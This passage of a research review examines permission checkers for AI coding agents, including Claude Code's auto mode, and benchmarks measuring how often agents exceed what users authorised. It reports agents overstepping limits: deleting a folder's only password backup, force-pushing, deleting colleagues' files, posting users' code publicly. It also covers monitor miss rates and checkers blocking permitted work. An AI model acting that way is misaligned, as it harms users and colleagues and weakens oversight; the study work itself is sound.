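Three people reviewed 300 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% to 97% of them. They confirmed every verdict that a model had missed a call or made a needless one, but agreed with only 88% to 93% of the verdicts that an argument was wrong. Deciding whether two values meant the same thing was therefore the hardest part of judging.

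Neither benchmark scored the same calls by both exact match and equivalence, so neither shows how many good calls exact matching rejects. Both also give the scorer a reference call, whereas a checker screening a live agent's calls has only the user's words and the context. The agreement rates in *PluginEval* therefore probably overstate how well an equivalence judge could do with a live agent.

### Rephrased requests and the agents themselves

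Whether a checker should tolerate paraphrase depends partly on whether agents understand it. If they tend to choose the wrong tool when the wording is unusual, then unusual wording is a reason to suspect their choice.

The evidence on small models suggests that simple rephrasing does little harm to accuracy. *Say It Another Way* (2025), a study of question answering, compares accuracy on original questions and on versions paraphrased by two methods. The accuracy of Gemma3-12B, the best of the models, fell from 82.5% to 82.0% with one method and 81.4% with the other on one set of questions, and from 56.7% to 55.5% and 54.3% on another. These are averages, and individual answers did change with the wording. None of the questions required a tool.

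*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) used example requests to find a pattern in a model's internal activity for each tool, then used the patterns to push the model towards a different tool. It didn't measure accuracy. In three small models, patterns built from paraphrases, such as "Is it raining in Tokyo?" for "What is the weather in Tokyo?", worked almost as well as those built from the original requests. Patterns built from indirect or ambiguous requests, such as "Should I bring a jacket to Oslo?", worked less well. This fits the idea that a model represents a plain paraphrase much like the original, but represents a request less clearly when the task has to be inferred.

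*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. Two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each trained on a different standard collection of tool calls, scored 46.8% and 48.8% on about 1,800 generated examples with deliberately varied requests. Each scored above 63% on the test from the other's collection, as did a model trained on the varied examples. The varied set also had more unusual argument values and more tempting wrong tools, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to wording. Training on the varied set also helped on a widely used benchmark, where that model scored 85.2%, against 77.8% and 77.1% for the other two.

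Greenstein and colleagues also asked a language model to paraphrase the requests in the standard collections. This slightly increased the measured variety of one collection but not the other. Tests that rely on machine-made paraphrases may therefore understate how much people's wording varies.

### Why most flags can be false

In the earlier example of a strict checker, about two in three interruptions were mistakes. The share is much higher if agents seldom propose ungrounded actions, meaning actions that nothing the user said supports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are ungrounded. The checker catches 9 of the 10, but it also flags 15% of the 990 valid actions, or about 149, because the user worded the request differently. About 94% of its 158 or so flags are then mistakes.

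In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are ungrounded, *s* the share of those that the checker catches and *f* the share of valid actions that it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Changing one number at a time shows which error matters most:

| Change to the example | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 148.5 | 6% |
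| The checker catches all 10 ungrounded actions | 10 | 148.5 | 6% |
| It flags 5% of valid actions | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| It flags 1% of valid actions | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |

The result improves a great deal if the checker tolerates more paraphrases, but barely improves if it catches every ungrounded action. In the original example, a user would see more than 16 false alarms for each real one, and many people would start approving flags without reading them. The checker would still flag 9 ungrounded actions, but users would approve some of them anyway. If the agent invented values more often, a larger share of the flags would be correct. With 100 ungrounded actions in 1,000 and the same detection and false-alarm rates, that share would be 40%.

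### What each remedy gives up

*Synonym lists* keep the check predictable, because a user can read the list and know in advance which words will pass. But their coverage is limited and grows slowly as synonyms are added, and each new word can bring a new meaning with it. If "drop" counts as deletion, then "drop the report in the shared folder" contains a word that permits deleting the report. In the Bell System Technical Journal paper, rarer words tended to be slightly more specific than common ones, so adding rarer synonyms may carry somewhat less of this risk.

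Its preferred solution was to recognize every word that users produce and offer them the most likely meanings to choose from. The right meaning was among the top three guesses at least 58% of the time for common things and at least 26% for recipes. This approach suits a search or a help page, but the researchers caution that guessing without confirmation "may be dangerously out of place" when carrying out commands.

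A designer can also keep the list short and teach users the words on it. In Brennan's experiments, users put questions to a simulated database. When it replied "by college, do you mean school?", users adopted its word at the next opportunity 94% of the time in writing and 88% in speech. When it only used "school" in its answer, they did so 37% of the time in writing and 58% in speech. Users would probably learn a checker's words quickly if it named the word it needed, but it would have to interrupt them for each new one.

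*Normalization* is predictable if the user knows which conventions it follows. It can turn "3 pm" into 15:00 every time, but "5/12" means May 12 to an American and December 5 to a Briton. It doesn't help with "get rid of", which is a paraphrase of "delete" rather than a different format.

*A judge of equivalence* can accept "get rid of" and "NYC" even if nobody listed them, and it can also detect "but not" if it reads the whole request. But users can no longer tell beforehand what will pass, because the judge may treat two similar sentences differently, and replacing it with a newer model may change the decisions even if the written rule stays the same.

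If the string match and the judge are combined, the judge has to examine calls that pass the string match as well as those that fail, at least when a call deletes or overwrites something. Sending the judge only the failures takes little compute and would help the user who typed "get rid of the test logs". But the agent could still delete the audit logs, because that call matches the request and would never reach the judge.

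## Language models that judge whether a request covers an action

A checker can also use a language model instead of string matching. The model reads the request and the proposed call and decides whether the request covers the call. The best-documented checker of this kind is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

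### How auto mode reaches a decision

Many tool calls never reach the model. Auto mode lets the agent read and search files freely. It also lets the agent edit most files inside the project, because the user can review the edits later with version control. The model judges the rest, such as shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files outside the project.

The model judges each call in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the call, it receives the same input again and is told to reason before deciding. Calls that pass the first stage run at once, so the slower second stage delays only flagged calls.

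The model applies written rules, and Anthropic's reference page for auto mode gives their order:

1. A hard rule blocks a matching action whatever the user said. The built-in one covers sending private data outside the organization.
2. A soft rule blocks a matching action unless an exception or the user's request lifts the block.
3. An exception lifts a soft block for routine work, such as installing software that the project already lists.
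4. The user's request lifts a remaining soft block if it "directly and specifically" describes the exact action.

One of the soft rules blocks force-pushing, which replaces a branch's history on the shared server with the user's version and can erase colleagues' work. The block is lifted if the user asks to "force-push this branch", but not if they ask to "clean up the repo".

The fourth step applies a principle that Anthropic states more broadly, that whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Because of the order of the rules, the checker applies this principle only to actions that match a blocking rule. Other actions can run whether or not the user mentioned them, so the user's wording matters mainly for actions that already look dangerous. If the principle applied to every call, the agent could hardly work, because it chooses nearly all of its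 commands itself.

When the checker blocks a call, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to the user.

### Consent and what it covers

In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user typed "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this, because the user may have meant another job and the one the agent picked may have been somebody else's.

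The user had authorized a cancellation without specifying the target, and the agent guessed. A provenance label would not have revealed the problem, because the identifier came from the cluster's reply, even though the agent had no good reason to choose it over the others.

In one miss, the checker took the request "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, though the user had not mentioned one. A PR, or pull request, is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review before the changes join the shared code. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had said anything that covered the action.

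The checker found evidence that the user had permitted something but did not check whether that permission covered the action. "Clean up the PR" may permit rewriting the description or removing leftover test code, but neither requires a force-push. The checker makes the same mistake when it treats one earlier approval as standing permission for similar actions.

Some programmers would defend the force-push because they think cleaning up a PR includes combining a dozen small changes into one, which requires a force-push if the changes are already on the server. A checker that requires an explicit request will block the force-push until these users ask for it by name. That seems reasonable when colleagues' work is at stake, but it is still a false block. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions to prevent such errors and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

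### What the checker reads

The checker reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations because an agent might argue the checker into a bad decision, for instance by saying the user had implicitly approved the action earlier.

Anthropic compared this input with two alternatives but published no figures for them. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the checker worse at catching overreaching actions. A checker that saw only tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest overreaching actions but also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. Without the request, a checker can judge how risky a force-push is but not whether the user asked for it.

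*Same Action, Different Justification* tested the same limitation with pairs of runs that ended in an identical action, which was authorized in only one run of each pair. Judges that saw only the tool, its target and its parameters scored close to zero on pairs that differed in the scope delegated to the agent.

Leaving out tool results also has drawbacks. For "cancel my job", the checker does not receive the cluster's list of jobs, so it cannot distinguish a safe identification from a guess. Anthropic acknowledges that the checker also cannot determine whether the agent found the identifier or invented it. The company accepted this mainly because hostile text could arrive through tool results. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the checker now receives some of the missing facts, including which changes are still unsaved in version control before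 a command that might discard them. It also checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination.

### Error rates on real work

In March 2026 Anthropic reported results for 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work with Claude Code and for 52 real overreaching actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards.

| | False-block rate (10,000 calls) | Miss rate (52 actions) |
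|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cut false blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it also led the checker to allow roughly five more of the 52 overreaching actions.

Of the two final figures, the 17% miss rate is much less precise. It represents about nine of 52 actions, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreaching action that nobody noticed. Anthropic adjusted the first stage using the same 52 actions, so that stage's 6.6% miss rate is probably optimistic.

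At these rates, only about one block in six is correct if one action in 1,000 is unauthorized, and about two in three are correct if one action in 100 is unauthorized. The false blocks do less harm here than if each one interrupted the user, because the agent usually tries another way.

Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

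### People and the checker on the same commands

That careful group may be small. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the percentage alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment, published in August 2026, with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor.

The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command itself never ran. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough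 to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The checker's catch rate did not change with session length.

The experiment is good evidence that people who approve a long run of requests will often approve a dangerous one, and that an automated checker can catch most of those. It is weaker evidence that a checker can judge whether a request covers an action. The commands were clearly dangerous, so a checker could block them without interpreting the request, whereas in most of the misses from March the checker had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than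 ordinary users, but knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It gave no false-block rate for the experiment.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they did in each mode.

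### A stress test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) independently tested auto mode on requests that were honest but often ambiguous. The 128 requests asked the agent to delete branches or stored files, cancel jobs, or restart faulty services. Some named the exact target, while others only hinted at it, as in "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The environment also contained similar objects that the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as another person's job for the same ticket.

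Each request had a fixed list of the objects the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a language model judged each one against the list for its request. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

| | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
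| The 160 that the checker judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the checker. In this environment, some of those files held the records of jobs and stored data, so editing one had the same effect as running a command. Of the 93 edits, 51 were unauthorized.

In the table's second row, the checker blocked 30% of the unauthorized actions it judged and 32% of the authorized ones, so on these tasks a block was no evidence that the user had withheld permission. The checker seems to have responded to risk instead. Auto mode blocked 35% of authorized actions when the target was in a high-impact setting, such as a live service, but only 9% in a low-impact setting. Its miss rate differed much less, at 75% in high-impact settings and 88% in low-impact ones.

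Ji and colleagues say their figures do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden objects side by side in their tests. They also used only one agent model, on synthetic tasks, with one run per request. Anthropic had warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the checker might allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks with a newer version of the checker, which allowed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones. They found that most of the unauthorized actions in their tests broke limits that the user had never stated.

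### Necessary steps that nobody names

Suppose a user writes, "Book half an hour with Dana next week." The agent has to read the user's calendar to find a free slot, which the request doesn't mention. A strict check that allows only the operations named in the request would block that step. A rule that lets agents read freely, like the one in auto mode, allows it but doesn't cover necessary steps that change something.

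Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have a language model grade how each proposed operation relates to the request. For the meeting with Dana, the four grades might apply like this:

| Grade | Relation to the request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the main thing the user asked for | Creating the calendar event |
| Prerequisite | Is completely necessary for a direct step, or for finding out what that step needs | Reading the user's calendar |
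| Supporting | Helps, but the agent could fulfil the request without it | Emailing Dana confidential sales figures as background |
| Misaligned | Has nothing to do with the request | Deleting old contacts |

The model also records whether the user wants an action at all, how clear the request is, whether the risk is high or low, and whether the call's arguments fit the request. It does not give a verdict. A fixed list of rules turns the five values into a decision, and the first rule that applies settles it:

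1. Deny the call if the user wanted only conversation, if the request is incomprehensible, or if the operation or its arguments are misaligned.
2. Deny a high-risk call if the request is ambiguous or the step is merely supporting.
3. Allow any remaining low-risk call.
4. Allow a direct or prerequisite step, even a high-risk one, if the request is clear.
5. Deny everything else.

(The published list has nine rules, since it states some of these conditions separately.)

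Reading the calendar passes because it is a low-risk prerequisite. Emailing the sales figures fails because disclosing them is risky and the booking doesn't require it. Grading the arguments separately from the operation catches a different error. Creating an event is a direct step, but the call fails if the agent invites the wrong Dana, because the arguments don't fit the request.

The rules are most open to dispute when a step is both necessary and risky. If the user's week is full, the agent cannot book the meeting without moving or cancelling something else. The model might grade cancelling Thursday's budget review as a prerequisite of a clear request, and the rules would then allow it. But the user may well prefer to wait a week for the meeting. Under Anthropic's principle, cancelling the review would be the agent's own choice and would need the user's permission. A designer could get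 a similar result in MetaPermit by limiting automatic approval of prerequisites to steps that only read data or are easy to undo.

Fixed rules also make decisions somewhat more repeatable. Ma and colleagues ran each of 50 queries through the system 20 times. The verdict was the same in all 20 runs for 42% of the queries, compared with 32% when the same model gave a verdict directly. All five recorded values stayed the same for only 6% of the queries, so the rules sometimes produced the same verdict from different values. The experiment measured whether verdicts were consistent, not whether they were correct, so a checker that blocked every action would have scored 100%.

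### How often agents overstep without a checker

The value of such a checker depends on how often agents propose actions that users haven't permitted. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 documented incidents. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing it and which actions would exceed it. The test environment doesn't block those actions, and every task can be finished without them.

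The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

That total includes tasks with planted hostile instructions. The most useful figure for honest requests in ordinary conditions is 23.5%, the share of runs in which agents overstepped on the benign versions of 87 matched pairs of tasks. The pressures in such tasks included vague instructions, tempting items next to the ones the user meant, and shortcuts around a tedious but proper procedure. Because the researchers built the tasks around known ways of overstepping, the figure is probably higher than the rate in everyday use. But they counted only the actions listed for each task, so they missed any other overstepping.

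Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.1% of the runs where they finished the task, almost the same as the overall rate. More reasoning also made little difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

Much of the overstepping did no direct harm. In the paper's opening example, Emily asks an agent only to suggest which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. She loses nothing important. A checker that looks for danger first could easily allow the archiving, which is simple to undo. Agents overstepped in 19.8% of runs on tasks where doing so caused no direct harm to safety or privacy.

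Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't show that asking prevented overstepping, since the agents that asked may have been more careful in other ways. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after its first unauthorized action. Anthropic says auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Fewer questions leave more for the checker to catch.

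Even judging these runs after the fact required interpretation. A language model decided whether each run had exceeded the authorization, and a person who independently labelled 100 of the runs agreed with it on 97. In one of the other three, a user had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The person thought the permission covered only the dates, while the model treated the extra details as part of the context.

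## Requests that leave the target or the limits unstated

In a project with three old branches, "delete the old branch" leaves the target open. Other requests leave the operation open, as in "sort out login-fix", or the limits, as in "delete the finished branches" from a user who would never want an agent to touch a colleague's work. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, define underspecification by these gaps: the instruction leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated. (Zimo Ji also led *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the stress test of auto mode.)

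When a request doesn't specify its target, the agent usually notices, because it finds, for example, three branches that fit one description. It often misses an unstated limit, because a request like "Delete the finished branches" sounds complete. An agent that deletes all twelve finished branches has followed the wording, even if the user wanted to keep some.

### Why a lexical check cannot fill the gap

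Suppose a user asks an agent to "delete the old branch", and the agent proposes deleting login-fix, one of the project's three branches. If a lexical grounding check uses only the request as its source, it blocks the call because the request doesn't contain that name. It would block deleting either of the other two branches for the same reason. If the project's list of branches also counts as a source, the check would allow the agent to delete any of the three. Either way, the check doesn't identify which branch the user meant.

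The check looks for values in the call that the request doesn't support, so it misses limits that the user intended but didn't state. For example, if a user asks an agent to "delete the finished branches" but means only their own, nothing in the wording of the request reveals that limit.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, tested a system that includes a check of this kind. One model plans the task but has no tools. For each step, it submits a goal and a word-for-word quotation from the user, and a program checks that the user wrote those words. A second, smaller model then decides what the user's words support and writes the tool call. The quotation check is good at catching invented requests. When the researchers added an instruction to the planner's copy of the user's message, the program rejected all 39 steps that quoted that instruction.

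The agent often changed the wrong object when a request described its target vaguely. The researchers ran 96 tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, after adding a sentence to each request to explain an obscure name for the environment. The agent made changes in 64 runs and changed a wrong object in 29 of them (45%). All 29 came from requests that covered a range of tickets, such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx". The 48 requests that gave an exact identifier or a single ticket produced none of these errors. Three other arrangements, including the planning model working alone, had similar error rates of 40% to 49%.

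The quotations were genuine, but the smaller model couldn't see the computing cluster, so it couldn't determine which jobs were stale and belonged to the user. The researchers also told it to decline whenever it couldn't tell whether the user had asked for the change, and the number of runs with a wrong object went from 29 to 30.

### Vague targets and wrong guesses

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench to measure what agents do with such requests. It contains 69 families of software-operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each draws on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. Every family has 32 versions of the request, which makes 2,208 prompts, while the environment and the correct action stay the same. Three factors vary:

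- how clearly the request states the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the target (four levels, from a full and unique name to "the old one")
- whether it places the action on a contained system or on a shared or live one, where a mistake does more damage (two levels)

The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, an open coding agent. They also ran Haiku in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex agent. In all five setups, the agent could act without asking the user to confirm. All three models are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, so the pattern of errors matters more than the exact rates.

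A program compared the environment before and after each run. It counted a run as a safe success only if the agent carried out the intended action and nothing more. The table covers the runs in which the agent acted. It compares the clearest wording with the vaguest, except in the last row, which compares a contained system with a shared one.

| Factor | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
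|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intended action | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Possible damage | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

The wrong-target rate for the vaguest requests is about what guessing would produce, since an agent that picked at random among four candidates would choose wrongly 75% of the time. The run logs support this reading, because they show that the agents could use the tools well but inferred a plausible object from the surroundings and acted on it without confirming. Vague wording about the action did less harm, because an agent can often work out what to do with an object once it knows which object the user means.

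Even when the request included the target's full, unique name, the agent exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs in which it acted, for instance by using a broader command than the task needed.

Agents acted somewhat less often as the target became vaguer, from 70.9% of runs at the clearest level to 59.5% at the vaguest. Cues about possible damage changed the rate only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%, and the change was small in all five combinations. The damage cues were the weakest of the three manipulations, because they had only two levels and changed only the wording, not the system itself.

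Depending on the combination, agents touched a wrong target or exceeded the scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract describes this range as a share of "runs", but the share of all scored runs is 27.0% to 46.3%. The ranking also depends on which runs are counted. DeepSeek-v4 has the highest rate over all runs, mainly because it acted in 83% of them, but one of the lowest rates over runs in which it acted. Codex-5.1-mini in Codex acted in about half of its runs and made one of these errors in two thirds of those.

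Agents also exceeded the scope more often on some kinds of task than on others. When the job was to change a single item, such as a ticket or a build file, they did so in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the area of work. The rate was 60% for deployment and network traffic, and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring. Changing a routing rule or a storage quota affects everything that shares it, including things the user never mentioned.

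### Why agents ask about targets more than aims

Haiku stopped to ask the user in 44.5% of all runs in Claude Code and 38.3% in OpenCode, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in only 1.7%. Asking became steadily more common as the target became vaguer, but not as the intended action did. Across the four levels of action wording, from clearest to vaguest, Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30%, 34%, 63% and 50% of runs.

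Ji and colleagues explain this by what an agent is able to ask. If the target is missing, the agent can see the candidates and ask, for example, which of three failed builds the user means. A vague aim gives it no such list, so it tends to guess or to stop with a plan. Possible damage gives the agent a reason for caution but no missing fact to ask about, so it prompts few extra questions. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly by giving agents a list of possible aims to choose from.

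How often the model asked the user a question also depended on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often ended with a trial run or a report. The researchers suspect that Codex gives the model a built-in way to ask.

If this explanation is right, missing limits should prompt even fewer questions than vague aims, because nothing in the request or the environment need reveal that a limit is missing. Users do notice the results. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a collection of failures that users reported, 7.5% of reports concerned agents that went beyond the task and 4.2% concerned agents that took a consequential step without the confirmation it called for. Only 1.2% concerned needless questions. (Agents that seldom ask will also attract few complaints about asking.)

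### Limits that nobody states

When a request leaves out a limit, an agent can complete the task but break the limit, and a user who checks only for completion would miss it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous, or removed them. It tested five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3, in four agent programs, with 20,160 runs in total. With unclear goals, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points. With unclear constraints, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0. The researchers estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them finish much of the incomplete work but would not prevent most of the constraint violations.

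In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of stating limits explicitly. In one scenario, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder with five files: two project files, two junk files, and an old backup that holds the only copy of the live system's passwords. A cautious agent would delete the junk files and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

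The benchmark Overeager-Bench includes 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differ only in a block of text headed "Scope of consent". The table gives the share of runs in which Claude Code overreached with each of three models.

| Model in Claude Code | With the consent statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

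The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% was measured in Claude Code running GLM-4.6, a model from another company. All three models overreached more without stated limits, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the benchmark's larger set of 500 scenarios, which also vary in prompt style, number of files and other features, GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of runs without stated limits and 11.8% with them. Chance could easily produce that difference. Results on the paired set were also unstable. Without stated limits, MiniMax-M2.7 overreached in 21.1% of one generated version of the scenarios and 6.6% of another. Qu and colleagues treat the large effect as an upper bound because it comes from scenarios that are especially sensitive to the wording.

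Differences between agent products were larger and steadier. On the 500 scenarios, the overreach rates for the three models that every product could run were:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the others, so doing less doesn't explain its low rates. The researchers attribute them to its asking before it continues. They may be right, but they had switched off interactive confirmation in OpenHands, as they had in Claude Code and Codex, so another feature of its design could be responsible. All of these rates are probably somewhat overestimated. In a sample of 50 runs, the scoring program flagged 25 as overreach, and human reviewers agreed with 19 of those flags.

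### Three checkers, before and after the limits are stated

When a request leaves the target or the limits unstated, a checker that reads the same request as the agent also lacks that information. Yang and colleagues examined how many of the checker's errors this explains. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the 128 tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* and recorded each action sent to a checker and the checker's decision. They counted an action as out of scope if it affected an object outside the task's reference answer.

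| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The checkers in Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of the authorized actions than of the out-of-scope ones. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but none of the three checkers reliably distinguished the two.

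For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the action broke appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The reference answer permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's file, and the checker approves. The file's record names its owner, but nobody has said that ownership matters.

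The researchers tested possible improvements by sending the recorded actions back to checkers without running them, changing one condition at a time. Stronger models didn't help. The Codex checker allowed 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77, and the Qwen Code checker allowed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's checker allowed 1 of 24, down from 10, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, the same change raised false blocks from 23 to 134.

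Giving the checker more facts about the targets didn't reduce misses either. Nine models used a common checking procedure in ten settings. The overall miss rate was 58% with the usual input, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% when the checker also received each object's current owner and status. The false-block rate fell from 25% to 16%.

Stating the limits made the largest difference. The researchers added to each request one sentence naming the permitted environment, owner and software component, or the protected branches if the request involved branches. For example, the sentence might permit deleting only files in the "dev" environment that belong to the user alex and the component "auth".

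| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex comes from two runs. These miss rates cover all 143 out-of-scope actions, although according to the paper's abstract they concern the 132 actions that broke unstated rules. The table of results gives 24, 84 and 35 actions for the three products, which add up to 143, and the percentages fit those numbers (67% is 16 of 24).

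The original-request figures also differ from those in the first table, because the researchers repeated the decisions to get a fair baseline. The same 24 Claude Code actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses in three runs, so small differences for that product mean little, but 2 misses is well below that range. Of the reductions in the table, only the fall in Codex's false blocks could plausibly be due to chance (*p* = 0.057).

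Both error rates fell, as one would expect when a checker gains information it lacked. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found the same with rules that apply to every request. He works for Agent Approve, a company with a product of this kind, and tested models that score an action against a list of rules. When he added examples and counterexamples to one-sentence rules, one leading model caught 98.2% of hazards, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%.

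Yang and colleagues then reran all 128 tasks in each of the three products with the limits stated, for a total of 384 reruns. No agent proposed an out-of-scope action, so the checkers had none to catch. In the original runs, 91 of the 384 tasks had ended with an out-of-scope change. The share of tasks with the correct final result rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

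Some errors remained when the checkers judged the old actions again. The Codex checker separately rates how clearly the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk, but its decision rule allowed 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the ground that the action was small or reversible.

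### Whether a checker can be wrong about an unstated rule

Authorization depends on what the user permits rather than on what the user typed, so a checker can miss an unstated rule without having judged badly. In *SudoBench* (2026), each request has a permitted and a forbidden version, which look identical to a model without information about authorization. Models got both versions right in 5.8% of pairs, and greater ability wouldn't raise that figure much.

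Whether the checker's approval counts as a mistake depends largely on where the hidden rule comes from. In the tasks that Yang and colleagues used, it comes from the benchmark's reference answers. Some of these rules confine a cleanup to a single software component that the request never mentions. A real user who typed the same words might have been happy for the agent to delete the other components' files too, and the checker would then have been right to approve.

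Zhang and colleagues took the limits in AuthorizationBench from documented cases where outside support existed for the claim that an agent had overstepped. In one task, the user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and allows it to consult an online forum. The agent posts a reply on the forum from the user's account and includes sensitive code. The user never said not to post, but few people would take permission to read a forum as permission to publish their code on it, so a checker that allowed the post would be wrong by any ordinary standard.

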